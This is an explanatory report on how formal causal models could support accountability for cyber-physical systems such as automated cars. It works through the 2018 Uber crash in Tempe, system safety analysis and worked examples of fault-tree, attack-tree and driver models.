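# Accountability for cyber-physical systems: how formal causal reasoning could support it

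## Cyber-physical systems, accountability and causal models

In a cyber-physical system, such as an automated car, drone, robot or industrial control system, software senses and acts on the physical world. Sensors feed measurements to a program, the program computes a command, and a motor, brake or valve carries it out, often with people nearby. When such a machine injures someone, a court, regulator or insurer will want to know who is accountable. This can be hard to determine because the machine's behavior depended on its makers, owner, user and surroundings at the time. A small branch of computer science tries to help by building mathematical models of the causes and effects in such systems, including the people involved. A computer can then use the model to work out what caused the injury.

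### Why accidents with these machines are hard to sort out

In *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2018) attribute the problem mainly to openness, meaning that cyber-physical systems work jointly with other systems that nobody could identify at design time. A car maker cannot list every vehicle, traffic signal and phone app that one of its cars will meet over fifteen years on the road. Software engineers normally prevent unexpected interactions between separately built parts by defining a contract at each interface, which states what each part may expect of the other. In the slides *Causal Models for Accountability*, Pretschner (2019) argued that contracts are not enough, because they describe an interface at only one level of detail and because it can be impossible to say where an open system ends.

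Nobody can test a cyber-physical system completely, because its surroundings vary too much and its controller is now often a neural network, a program that engineers train on examples and cannot read line by line. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, note that engineers can often only tune these systems by trial, without any full guarantee of how they will behave after release. Better training reduces failures, but those that remain are rarer and less expected. Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, give an example of how a repair can go wrong. Early self-driving software stopped for unknown obstacles and held up traffic, so engineers had it pull over instead. One car later hit a pedestrian and dragged the person along the road while trying to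 pull over.

Nobody can undo the physical effects of a cyber-physical system the way a bank can restore its ledger to the last good state after booking a wrong payment, so accountability cannot replace prevention. In data protection, some researchers have proposed doing less to prevent misuse and tracing it afterwards instead. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) describes a hospital system that lets a doctor open another doctor's patient file, since it could be an emergency, and logs the request for later review. The hospital accepts that a few doctors will open files without good reason. Nobody would accept preventable accidents from a fleet of cars in the same way. For cyber-physical systems, accountability has to deal with the accidents that prevention missed. Kacianka and Pretschner say that it will not stop the unwanted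 event, but it can help people find the root cause, repair the design and supply evidence in a legal case.

### Accountability as a limit on power

The word "accountability" long predates computers and comes from political thought, where it names one way of keeping officials in check. *Mapping accountability* (Lindberg, 2013) surveys its use across the social sciences. The central idea is that when a principal (such as the citizens) hands decision-making power to an agent (such as the government), there must be a mechanism for holding the agent to account, with sanctions available. Other methods of limiting power that Lindberg lists include economic pressure, public shame and violence. Accountability applies only to those who have some discretion, not to those who merely carry out someone else's will.

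Scholars disagree about the details of accountability, above all the purpose of sanctions, and a later section compares their definitions. In Mark Bovens's widely used definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

An automated car has power in the sense that it can hit someone, but punishing it is pointless because it feels neither pain nor remorse. Kacianka (2022), in the thesis *Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore looks for the people and companies who exercise power through the machine. The argument for using causal models is that accountability restricts power, power is the capacity to influence people or outcomes, and influence is a matter of cause and effect, so a model of causes and effects will show what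 power there is to restrict. This defines "power" narrowly, as the ability to affect a particular chain of events, and Kacianka admits that the term is far more complex. The narrow sense is probably enough for deciding who could have prevented a crash.

The rest of this report distinguishes between four terms, and one accident can show how they differ. A taxi runs into the car in front. The taxi driver, an employee of the taxi firm, was reading a message and did not brake. The taxi's automatic emergency brake did not engage either, because the manufacturer had fitted a defective sensor.

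*Causation* concerns only what produced what. The driver's failure to brake and the automatic brake's failure both contributed to the collision. A patch of oil could also have contributed, even though it cannot be blamed.

For Kacianka, *responsibility* requires both a commitment to act in a certain way and the ability to change the outcome. Traffic law required the driver to watch the road, and the driver could have prevented the crash by braking. The manufacturer had likewise committed to supplying a working brake. If the driver had fainted without warning, the failure to brake would still have been a cause of the collision, but the driver would not have been responsible for it.

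*Liability* means having to pay or suffer a penalty under the law. In many legal systems, the taxi firm would have to pay for what its driver did at work even if the firm had done everything properly, so someone can be liable without being responsible in the sense just given.

*Accountability*, finally, is a standing arrangement that exists before any crash. The firm entrusted a car to the driver and may demand an explanation of how the driver used it. A safety regulator may demand records from the manufacturer. The manufacturer might hand them over, explain the defect to the regulator's satisfaction and pay nothing. Kacianka and Pretschner likewise argued that calling for accountability after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 meant calling for an explanation of the chain of events, and did not automatically imply liability or punishment for the company or its safety driver.

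Definitions of these terms vary. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) defined accountability as the position of a person or company whose responsibility a causal model has made transparent, so that a principal can ask for an account and assign blame. A year later, the thesis used nearly the same definition for "liability" and kept "accountability" for the restriction of power. Since usage can change this much even within one research group, it is worth checking what each author means.

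Software can provide only part of accountability. Albiston and colleagues adopt a distinction between technical and legal accountability. A system is technically accountable if it produces evidence that nobody can alter unnoticed and that lets an outsider establish what happened, why, and who or what was responsible. Causal models are part of technical accountability. Political and legal processes must then use the evidence to hold someone to account.

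### A causal model of one collision

These models are structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Each is a triple $M = (\mathcal{U}, \mathcal{V}, \mathcal{F})$. The set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model and which the modeller has chosen not to explain. The set $\mathcal{V}$ contains the endogenous variables, whose causes are of interest. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains one equation for each endogenous variable, giving its value in terms of the other variables.

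The taxi collision needs three endogenous variables, each either 0 or 1. Let $D = 1$ if the driver fails to brake, $A = 1$ if the automatic brake fails, and $C = 1$ if the taxi hits the car in front. Assume that either brake alone would have stopped the taxi in time, so that it collides only if both fail. The equations are

$$D = U_D, \qquad A = U_A, \qquad C = D \times A.$$

Because $D$ and $A$ can only be 0 or 1, multiplying them acts as a logical "and", so $C$ is 1 only when both are 1. The exogenous variable $U_D$ represents everything that determines whether the driver brakes (the phone, tiredness, the view ahead), and $U_A$ represents everything that determines whether the automatic brake works. A set of values for the exogenous variables is called a context, and it determines the values of all the other variables. On the day of the accident the context was $U_D = 1$ and $U_A = 1$,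 so $D = 1$, $A = 1$ and $C = 1 \times 1 = 1$, which represents a collision.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes whatever depends on it. Making the driver brake means replacing the equation $D = U_D$ with $D = 0$ and leaving the other equations unchanged. The automatic brake still fails, because its equation does not depend on the driver, so $A = 1$. Then $C = 0 \times 1 = 0$, so there is no collision. $U_D$ is still 1, which means the message still arrived, but the driver brakes regardless. The result is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. In this case, if the driver had braked, the taxi would not have hit the car in front.

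That calculation is also the but-for test that lawyers have long used, under which an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The driver's failure meets this test. The brake's failure does too, since setting $A = 0$ while $D$ stays at 1 gives $C = 1 \times 0 = 0$. Both failures are therefore causes, and the fact that a working automatic brake would have prevented the crash does not help the driver's case on causation.

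An investigator who asks what would have prevented a crash needs to know the effects of interventions, not just which events tend to occur together. Kacianka's thesis illustrates the difference with a drone and the control stick on its remote control. In six observations, the stick moves three times. The drone moves each of those times and once more, perhaps because of a gust of wind. Seeing the drone move therefore raises the probability that the stick moved from a half to three quarters. But moving the drone by hand doesn't make the stick any more likely to move. Observing either a cause or its effect gives information about the other, whereas intervening on the effect doesn't change the cause.

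The but-for test is known to fail when either of two faults is sufficient for the outcome. Kacianka's 2021 paper describes two drivers, Alice and Bob, who collide at an intersection. Alice is texting and Bob runs a red light, and either fault is sufficient for the crash. The equation becomes $C = \max(D_A, D_B)$, where $D_A$ and $D_B$ stand for the two faults, so the cars collide if at least one is present. Without Alice's texting, $C = \max(0, 1) = 1$, so the crash still happens. The same is true without Bob's fault. By this test, neither fault caused the crash, which is absurd. The formal definition of an actual cause, set out in a later section, is largely an attempt to handle such cases correctly.

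The arithmetic in both cases is trivial, but the choice between multiplication and the maximum is a factual claim about brakes, speeds and distances. If the taxi driver could have stopped in time only with the automatic brake's help, the first equation is wrong and so is every conclusion drawn from it. The advantage of the model is that it makes this claim explicit, so the other side can challenge it.

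### General causes and the cause of one event

"Texting while driving causes accidents" is a general causal claim (the literature calls this type causality). It describes a tendency, usually holds only with some probability, and supports predictions. "Alice's texting caused this accident" is a claim of actual causality, about one event that has already happened. The general claim can be true while the claim about Alice is false, for example if she was texting at a red light when a truck hit her car from behind.

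Designers need general claims. If drivers fail to brake in one emergency out of 100 and the automatic brake independently fails in one out of 50, the taxi will collide in one emergency out of 5,000. Halving the brake's failure rate would make that one in 10,000. Independence is a big assumption, though, because drivers who trust the automatic brake may well watch the road less. General claims can also show where to intervene. In Kacianka's version of the texting example, texting leads to distraction and distraction leads to accidents, so a device that detects distraction could prevent crashes without a ban on phones.

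These figures are of little use to an investigator once the taxi has crashed. The investigator already knows that both brakes failed, however unlikely that was, and wants to know which failures caused this crash. Elimelech and colleagues conclude that the statistical, forward-looking framework is unsuitable for explaining specific and possibly rare failures, and they use actual causality instead.

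Pretschner's slides propose that investigators reuse the designers' models. Safety engineers routinely draw fault trees, diagrams that break an accident down into combinations of failures joined by "and" and "or". (The equation $C = D \times A$ is a fault tree with a single "and".) Before an accident, the tree shows the ways the accident could happen. Afterwards, an investigator fills in the values recorded in the logs and reasons about which of those ways it did happen. The investigator reuses the tree's structure, which records what depends on what, but not its probabilities.

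How well this works depends on an assumption that Kacianka states openly, that a good model for predicting what a system will do is also a good model for explaining what it did. This seems reasonable for a closed system. But an accident in an open system may have come about through a connection missing from the model, because nobody knew about the other connected system at design time. The investigator would then have to extend the model before reasoning with it, already knowing the outcome and watched by parties with a stake in what is added.

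### Where the research comes from

Much of the formal work on accountability began in computer security. In *Accountability*, Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) proposed a general definition for cryptographic protocols and applied it to contract signing, voting and auctions. They found one protocol unusable in practice and suggested a fix. Künnemann and colleagues defined accountability through causation, so that a protocol provides it if the protocol can always identify the parties whose deviation from the rules caused a security violation. Kacianka objects in a thesis that this line of work confuses causality with accountability, and finding the culprit does leave open to whom the culprit must answer. At the Technical University of Munich, the group around Pretschner and Kacianka studied systems that act on their physical surroundings. *Towards a unified model of accountability infrastructures*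 (2016) was an early paper from this work. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme called *Designing Accountable Software Systems (DASS)*, which required each project to include a specialist in software design and another in law or a social science. Albiston and colleagues count 42 awards at 34 institutions between 2021 and 2023. NSF has since archived that call. A smaller one, *Proposals for the Future of Designing Accountable Software Systems (DASS)*, invited exploratory projects, with a final deadline in April 2025. In October 2023, computer scientists met philosophers, political scientists and lawyers for a week at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues report in *Accountable Software Systems* that the closing exercise produced more questions than answers. Work on single failures has picked up in 2026.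 Elimelech and colleagues explained the crashes of a simulated car on a track with obstacles, and *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* followed in October.

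## Why a model of the machine alone is not enough

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time an automated car had killed a pedestrian. Much of the explanation for the crash lay outside the car. Most of what follows comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a detailed reconstruction by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

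### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, a modified Volvo was driving itself at about 44 mph along a lit road, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
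|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
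| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of movement to use in predicting a path. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had recognised an emergency, but it did not brake hard. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software first waited one second, without any alert, while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car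 hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, and the Volvo's brake module could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the car's own emergency brake active. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

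Uber relied on Vasquez to handle emergencies, but her phone was streaming a television show. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this, saying that the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone.

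Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to note the software's mistakes. In autumn 2017, after fitting a tablet that made note-taking easier, it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Supervisors could watch video recorded inside the cars but rarely did. In less than a year they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules and fired nine of them, yet the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's video. The unit had no dedicated safety manager.

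The road and the state also played a part. Herzberg crossed from a median whose decorative brickwork looked like a footpath, though signs there prohibited pedestrians from crossing, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. She had taken enough methamphetamine to impair her judgment. Arizona did not require companies testing with a person in the car to submit an application or a safety plan, and Uber submitted neither.

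The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight as factors. The NTSB has no mandate to determine fault, so these are not findings of fault.

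Only the driver, Vasquez, was prosecuted. Polk (2019), a prosecutor from another county who took the case because the local office had worked with Uber, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. She returned the driver's case to the local office. According to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The defence argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had had "one job and one job only". Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

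### What a fault model can express

*Extending Causal Models from Machines into Humans* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2019) uses a fault tree for a car that fails to stop. One branch covers brakes that fail when the driver or software applies them. The other covers working brakes that neither applies, which is what happened in the Tempe crash. The NTSB found no mechanical defect, and the driving software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software behaved as its engineers had designed it to, so an investigator looking for a broken part would have found none.

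A technical model can still express much of what happened. It could have variables for the classification, the discarded positions, the one-second wait and the Volvo's automatic braking. The simulations after the crash were in effect interventions on such variables. Volvo simulated the encounter with the car's automatic braking switched back on, and Uber simulated it with newer software, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The model could even include Vasquez's inattention as a variable labelled "driver does not brake", which would represent her as one more component that can fail.

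But such a box does not show why the driver was not watching or who should have made sure that someone was watching. The unwatched video and Arizona's lack of requirements are not states of the car. An engineer could add a box for "no second operator", but it would not record that Uber had removed the operator or that anyone could demand an explanation for the removal.

For example, the classifier's errors were very probably a cause of Herzberg's death, since the newer software avoided the crash in simulation. A classifier cannot owe anyone an account of its errors, but the engineers who designed it, the managers who put it on a public road and the officials who let them can. A model meant to support accountability therefore has to be a joint model, which includes these people and connects them to the technical parts they influenced.

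### Why "human error" is not enough

"Human error" describes what Vasquez did accurately enough, but an explanation of the crash should go further. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, asked why a driver would glance at her phone 23 times in three minutes, and pointed out that she had completed the same trip 73 times without trouble. Most people would find it hard to keep watching for a failure after that many trips without one.

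Kacianka and colleagues call "human error" an unsatisfying, generic answer and want to extend the causal chain beyond it. Suppose a car crashes because its driver pressed a red button. If drivers are taught to press the red button in every emergency, the training is also part of the explanation, and changing it could prevent another crash. Uber's changes after Tempe fit this argument. The company put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. If the explanation had ended with Vasquez's error, the only fix it suggested would have been to hire a better driver.

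An inquiry into accountability needs to reach the people who had a duty and could have changed the outcome by fulfilling it, and it can reasonably stop there. It need not explain everything that made them who they were, even if the causal chain continues from their training to the budget for it, and from the budget to an investor.

### Blame and the nearest operator

An inquiry that stops too early can produce what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which people wrongly attribute responsibility for an action to someone who had limited control over an automated system (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and, one might add, the company behind it. Memex's *Moral crumple zones* groups Uber's safety driver with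 the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France flight.

Vasquez fits the description only partly. She could take control at any moment, and if the NTSB's estimate is right she had enough time to do so, so she did bear responsibility. She would have been less responsible if she had been watching the road but relying on the car to warn her, because nobody can respond usefully to an alert that sounds 0.2 seconds before impact. The legal consequences do fit the description, because no criminal court ever examined the decision by Uber's managers to leave one person alone with a dull task and not to check on her.

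A joint model would include the managers' decisions as well as the driver's, so an investigator who wanted to leave out the managers' decisions would have to say why. The model would not settle how to share out blame, and it could well show that the operator deserves most of it.

### Delegation that the code does not show

Delegation is another reason to include people in the model. Accountability is meant to keep transfers of power in check, and these transfers often happen in contracts, staffing plans and training manuals, which an analysis of the software does not cover.

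For example, Uber's one-second wait appears in the code as a period when the car does not brake. Only the operating procedures show that the driver was supposed to brake instead, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the pedal. When Uber removed the second operator, it left the power to prevent a crash with one person. A company could make such a change without altering the driving software, so a model built only from the software would look the same before and after.

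A model of the machine alone also leaves out power that people have but do not use. Uber's supervisors could have watched the video and taken a distracted driver off the road, and Arizona could have demanded a safety plan. These powers left no trace in the car's data because nobody used them, but they matter for accountability.

### The older tradition of system safety

Well before anyone proposed causal models for accountability, safety engineers had concluded that accidents need to be studied together with the organisations around them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, set out an influential version of this view in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and later in the book *Engineering a Safer World*. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her account, an accident happens when nobody adequately enforces a constraint needed to keep the system safe, which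 can happen even if every component works as designed.

The analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who controls whom, running from legislators and regulators through company managers down to the operator and the machine. Each controller acts on the level below, gets feedback from it, and relies on some understanding of that level's current state. For accidents, Leveson developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), in which the analyst asks of each controller in turn what it was supposed to do for safety, what it did, and why that seemed sensible at the time.

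In Tempe, one constraint would be that somebody must always be watching the road. Vasquez was supposed to enforce it by watching, and her supervisors by making sure that she did. The supervisors did not use the feedback available from the camera, so they could go on believing that she was attentive. Arizona's officials, who had not asked Uber for a safety plan, had even less information. This analysis uses no equations and arrives at much the same list of failures as the NTSB's.

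Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has applied this tradition to AI, notably in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Dobbe argues that examining an algorithm alone cannot establish that it is safe, because the hazards arise from how people and institutions use it. Safety constraints therefore have to cover those people and institutions as well as the algorithm. This helps with accountability, because when a constraint fails, a regulator can question whoever had to enforce it.

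The great strength of Leveson's approach is that it can include factors such as a poor safety culture, which an analyst can describe and document but would struggle to turn into a variable with an equation. It also handles feedback loops easily. In a standard structural causal model, no variable may depend on itself, even indirectly, so the modeller has to split a loop into successive time steps. Because CAST is meant for learning and avoids assigning blame, witnesses may also be more willing to talk.

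A control structure cannot be used to calculate whether a particular failure made a difference. One for Tempe would show weak supervision and weak state oversight, but not whether Herzberg would have lived if either had been better. A court that has to distinguish between several parties needs to know this. A causal model can provide the answer if its equations are right, and Kacianka stresses that it can also clear people by proving that they had no influence on the outcome. The NTSB's work shows the gap between the two approaches, because it could cite simulations of what the brakes would have done but had to rely on judgment to conclude that Uber's safety culture had contributed. The approaches could be combined by using the control structure as a checklist of the people and connections that a causal model should include.

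### Are people too unpredictable to model?

The main objection to joint models is that people are harder to model than machines. An engineer can measure how a brake responds to a command and write an equation for it, but no one has an equation that predicts when a bored driver will pick up a phone. Kacianka and colleagues concede much of this. Engineers can monitor a machine as closely as they like, but observations of people are "incomplete and fuzzy", and they consider it often next to impossible to connect a general model of human behavior to what one person did on one occasion.

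The usual reply is that a model can include a decision without predicting it. In Kacianka's thesis, how a person decides is always exogenous, and the equations describe only the decision's effects. Whether Vasquez watches the road is an input, and the model computes what the car does in each case. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds was made this way. It depended on sight lines, speed and braking distance, and would be the same whatever her reason for looking down.

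I find this reply convincing for the effects of a decision but less so for its causes.

 

Nothing inside a model can influence an exogenous variable. If a model treats Vasquez's choice to look at her phone as exogenous, it cannot represent Uber's lax supervision as having encouraged that choice. Yet the NTSB concluded that the company's poor safety culture had contributed to her distraction.

A modeller can preserve some of Uber's influence. One variable could represent whether anyone in the car was watching the road, and depend on both Vasquez's choice and Uber's decision to remove the second operator. With both decisions still exogenous, the model can show that an attentive second operator might have prevented the crash. But to represent the claim that drivers use their phones more when they expect nobody to check, the model needs an equation for how people react to supervision, probably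 one with probabilities. Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules, which suggests that the temptation was common but does not establish what Vasquez would have done had she known that someone was watching.

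## Building one model of the machine, its users and its makers

Much of the material for a joint model usually exists already. Safety engineers draw fault trees for a new car or drone, security engineers draw attack trees, and psychologists who study driving record what drivers do in common situations. All of these describe causes and effects. In the method used by Kacianka and Pretschner's group in Munich, a modeller converts each document into equations, merges them, and asks experts to correct and extend the result.

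Kacianka and colleagues used the example of a car joining a freeway. Car A is on the ramp behind car C, and its driver wants to enter a gap in the nearest lane, between car D in front and car B behind. Car A has a collision avoidance system that can brake for the car ahead. It also has a blind-spot warning light, which can alert the driver to B but cannot brake the car. The model should help an investigator explain either of two possible accidents, one in which A hits C from behind on the ramp and one in which A hits B while merging.

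### Fault trees and attack trees

The fault tree for car A, from the previous section, has one branch for brakes that fail and another for working brakes that nobody applies. The leaves are the items at the bottom, such as a failed wheel brake module or an object that the software misclassifies.

To translate the tree, the modeller turns every item into an endogenous variable, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every "and" or "or" that joins items becomes an equation. Writing $\lor$ for "or" and $\land$ for "and", one of them is

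$$\text{SystemFailure} = \text{Misclassified} \lor \text{SoftwareError}.$$

A leaf has nothing below it from which to compute its value, so the modeller adds a matching exogenous variable and sets the leaf equal to it. This makes the leaf endogenous, and in this framework only endogenous variables can be causes. An investigator later sets the exogenous variables from the car's records.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) argues that trees are too restrictive, partly because the usual calculations assume that the basic failures are independent. Fog, for example, can blind a camera and a driver at once. The translation relaxes this assumption slightly by giving all copies of the same leaf in a tree a single exogenous variable, so one event can have several effects.

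In the thesis, Kacianka acknowledges not having proved that the equations mean the same as the original tree. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, have since proved it for trees that use only "and" and "or". For any combination of basic failures, the equations have exactly one solution, and it matches the tree's result. Timing is harder to model because a plain "and" does not specify whether two faults must occur together or within some window, and a standard causal model has no clock. Adding time steps, as for feedback loops, would help, but Kacianka notes that this is not yet common practice.

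Attack trees work the same way, with an attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. An attacker could make car A crash by disabling its brakes or by hacking the collision avoidance system. To hack it, the attacker would first get into the car's network, through the entertainment system or the radio link to other cars, and then exploit the collision avoidance system's control unit.

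An attack tree usually leaves out the people who might carry out the attack, which is a serious omission for accountability. Ibrahim, Rehwald and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Model Extraction from Attack Trees to Attribute Malicious Insiders Attacks*, add suspects for attacks by a company's own staff, whom the company can list in advance. Suppose that stealing an encryption key takes a passphrase ($P$) and a key file ($K$), and that Suzy and Billy have access to both. Copying the whole attack for each suspect gives

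$$\text{Theft} = (P_S \land K_S) \lor (P_B \land K_B),$$

which leaves out the case in which Suzy gets the passphrase and Billy the file. Copying each step separately gives

$$\text{Theft} = (P_S \lor P_B) \land (K_S \lor K_B),$$

which also covers collusion.

If the logs show that Suzy and Billy each completed the whole attack, the model also needs to represent whose theft preempted the other's. The tool of Ibrahim and colleagues decides this with a "suspiciousness metric", which can include a person's privileges or criminal record. If Suzy scores higher, the tool adds "and not Suzy" to Billy's equation. This is a poor basis for blaming anyone, because a criminal record, unlike a timestamp, is not evidence of who got there first. The modeller can override the link and should do so in a real dispute.

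### From a driver's task to equations

To model the driver, Kacianka and colleagues started with a hierarchical task analysis, which repeatedly splits a task into smaller sub-tasks that together complete it. Researchers draw up these analyses from questionnaires, experiments or safety records. They can then turn the sub-tasks into rules for a cognitive architecture, a program that simulates how people perceive, remember and move. One such rule replaces the active goal "monitor traffic" with three smaller goals: look at the blind-spot warning, look through the windshield and look in the left mirror. The program can also use data on how long such actions take to estimate whether a driver had time for them.

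These rules describe driving that goes well, whereas an accident model needs to represent what went wrong. The modeller therefore has to invert them. "Check the mirror" becomes "did not check the mirror", and the connections between sub-tasks may change too. In the freeway model, looking at either the warning light or the mirror is enough to notice car B, so a crash requires the driver to neglect both. The driver must also have failed to let B pass. With $\neg$ for "not", the driver's equations are

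$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{HitB} &= \text{NoWarningCheck} \land \text{NoMirrorCheck} \land \neg\text{LetPass}\\
\text{HitC} &= \text{NoFrontCheck}\\
\text{DriverFailure} &= \text{HitB} \lor \text{HitC}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Kacianka and colleagues did this inversion by hand because only some of the items needed inverting. For loops, such as when a driver finds the gap too small, lets B pass and starts again, the modeller has to choose a number of attempts and justify it. The variables can also be vague. Kacianka asks in the thesis whether "looking into the mirror" means that the driver saw what was in it, or recognised it as a car. An eye-tracking camera could show where the driver looked, but not what the driver saw or recognised.

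### The joined model and the two collisions

The fault tree had a leaf for driver failure, so Kacianka and colleagues attached the driver model there. They split the attack tree, putting "disable brakes" under brake failure and the hack under software error. They also added an item of their own, the lack of an evasive maneuver. With the names shortened, the upper part of the joined model is

$$
\begin{aligned}
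\text{Collision} &= \text{BrakesFail} \lor \text{NobodyBrakes} \lor \text{NoEvasion}\\
\text{NobodyBrakes} &= \text{SystemFailure} \lor \text{DriverFailure}\\
\text{NoEvasion} &= \text{DriverFailure}\\
\text{SoftwareError} &= \text{NetworkAccess} \land \text{ExploitControlUnit}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose car A has hit car C, and the investigator has ruled out a mechanical brake failure. The branch about car B is irrelevant. If there is evidence that someone hacked the collision avoidance system, the combined cause in the model is the driver's failure to watch the road ahead and the software error that the hack produced. Finding this combined cause requires both the fault tree and the driver model.

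The published equations, however, do not quite fit the story. Kacianka and colleagues stipulate that this collision happens only if the system malfunctions *and* the driver makes a mistake, but the second equation joins the two with "or". If both failures start at 1, setting SystemFailure to 0 repairs the system, but NobodyBrakes is still $0 \lor 1 = 1$ and the car still crashes. To match the stipulation, the equation should use "and", as the taxi's does, and the missing evasive maneuver should matter only for car B. A manufacturer could use the published version to argue that a working collision avoidance system would have made no difference.

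The paper also suggests adding a preemption link between the system's failure and the driver's. If the driver's failure preempts the system's, the model represents an ordinary car whose driver must always pay attention, and if the link runs the other way, it represents a fully automated car. The link records an assumption about who was in charge, and the paper considers neither direction right in general.

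In the other accident, car A hits car B. None of A's equipment could have braked for B, so the cause must lie in the driver's branch of the model. HitB can be 1 only if all three of its conditions hold, so the investigator can deduce that the driver ignored the warning light, did not check the mirror and did not let B pass. Traffic law usually requires the merging car to yield, which also suggests that the driver is responsible. But the model has no variable for a warning light that fails to come on, so an investigator using it would blame only the driver even if the light was broken and the driver was relying on it.

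### Adding the makers

The freeway model contains a machine, a driver and an attacker, but no manufacturer. In the thesis, Kacianka represents what an organisation does as a variable with arrows to whatever it influences and, as with a driver, leaves the decision behind it exogenous. One example is a manufacturer that hires developers to write a drone's software:

$$D_i = M_i \times U_i, \qquad S = D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_n.$$

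The variable $M_i$ is 1 if the manufacturer hired developer $i$ and 0 if not, $U_i$ is the work that this developer would do, and $S$ is the finished software. Setting $M_i$ to 0 removes the developer's contribution. Treating $S$ as a sum of the developers' contributions can only be a placeholder, since removing one person's code from a real program tends to break the rest.

Single decisions are easier to model. For car A, an investigator could add a variable for whether the manufacturer left a known hole in the control unit unrepaired:

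$$\text{ExploitControlUnit} = \text{Attempt} \land \text{Unrepaired}, \qquad \text{Unrepaired} = U_R.$$

If the manufacturer had repaired the hole, the attempt would have failed and there would have been no software error. The model now connects a decision by the manufacturer to a collision on a ramp. A later section addresses the separate question of who had promised to repair such holes.

If a model has no arrow or chain of arrows from the manufacturer to the drone's movement, it implies that nothing the manufacturer did could have changed that movement. Even a very abstract model can therefore be enough to clear someone, but it is also easy to leave out an arrow by accident.

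### When two models overlap

The driver model was easy to attach because it only added detail below a leaf of the fault tree. Software can always make this kind of join once somebody has confirmed that the two names refer to the same event. Merging is harder when two models each describe the same variable in their own way.

Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, set out when this can work. Take a variable $C$ that appears in both a simple and a detailed model. The detailed model "dominates" the simple one with respect to $C$ if it meets three conditions:

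- The direct causes of $C$ in the simple model are also the nearest causes of $C$ in the detailed one, ignoring variables that the simple model lacks.
- In the detailed model, every path from an exogenous variable to $C$ passes through one of those causes.
- If someone sets all the other shared variables to the same values in both models, both give the same value of $C$, whatever the context.

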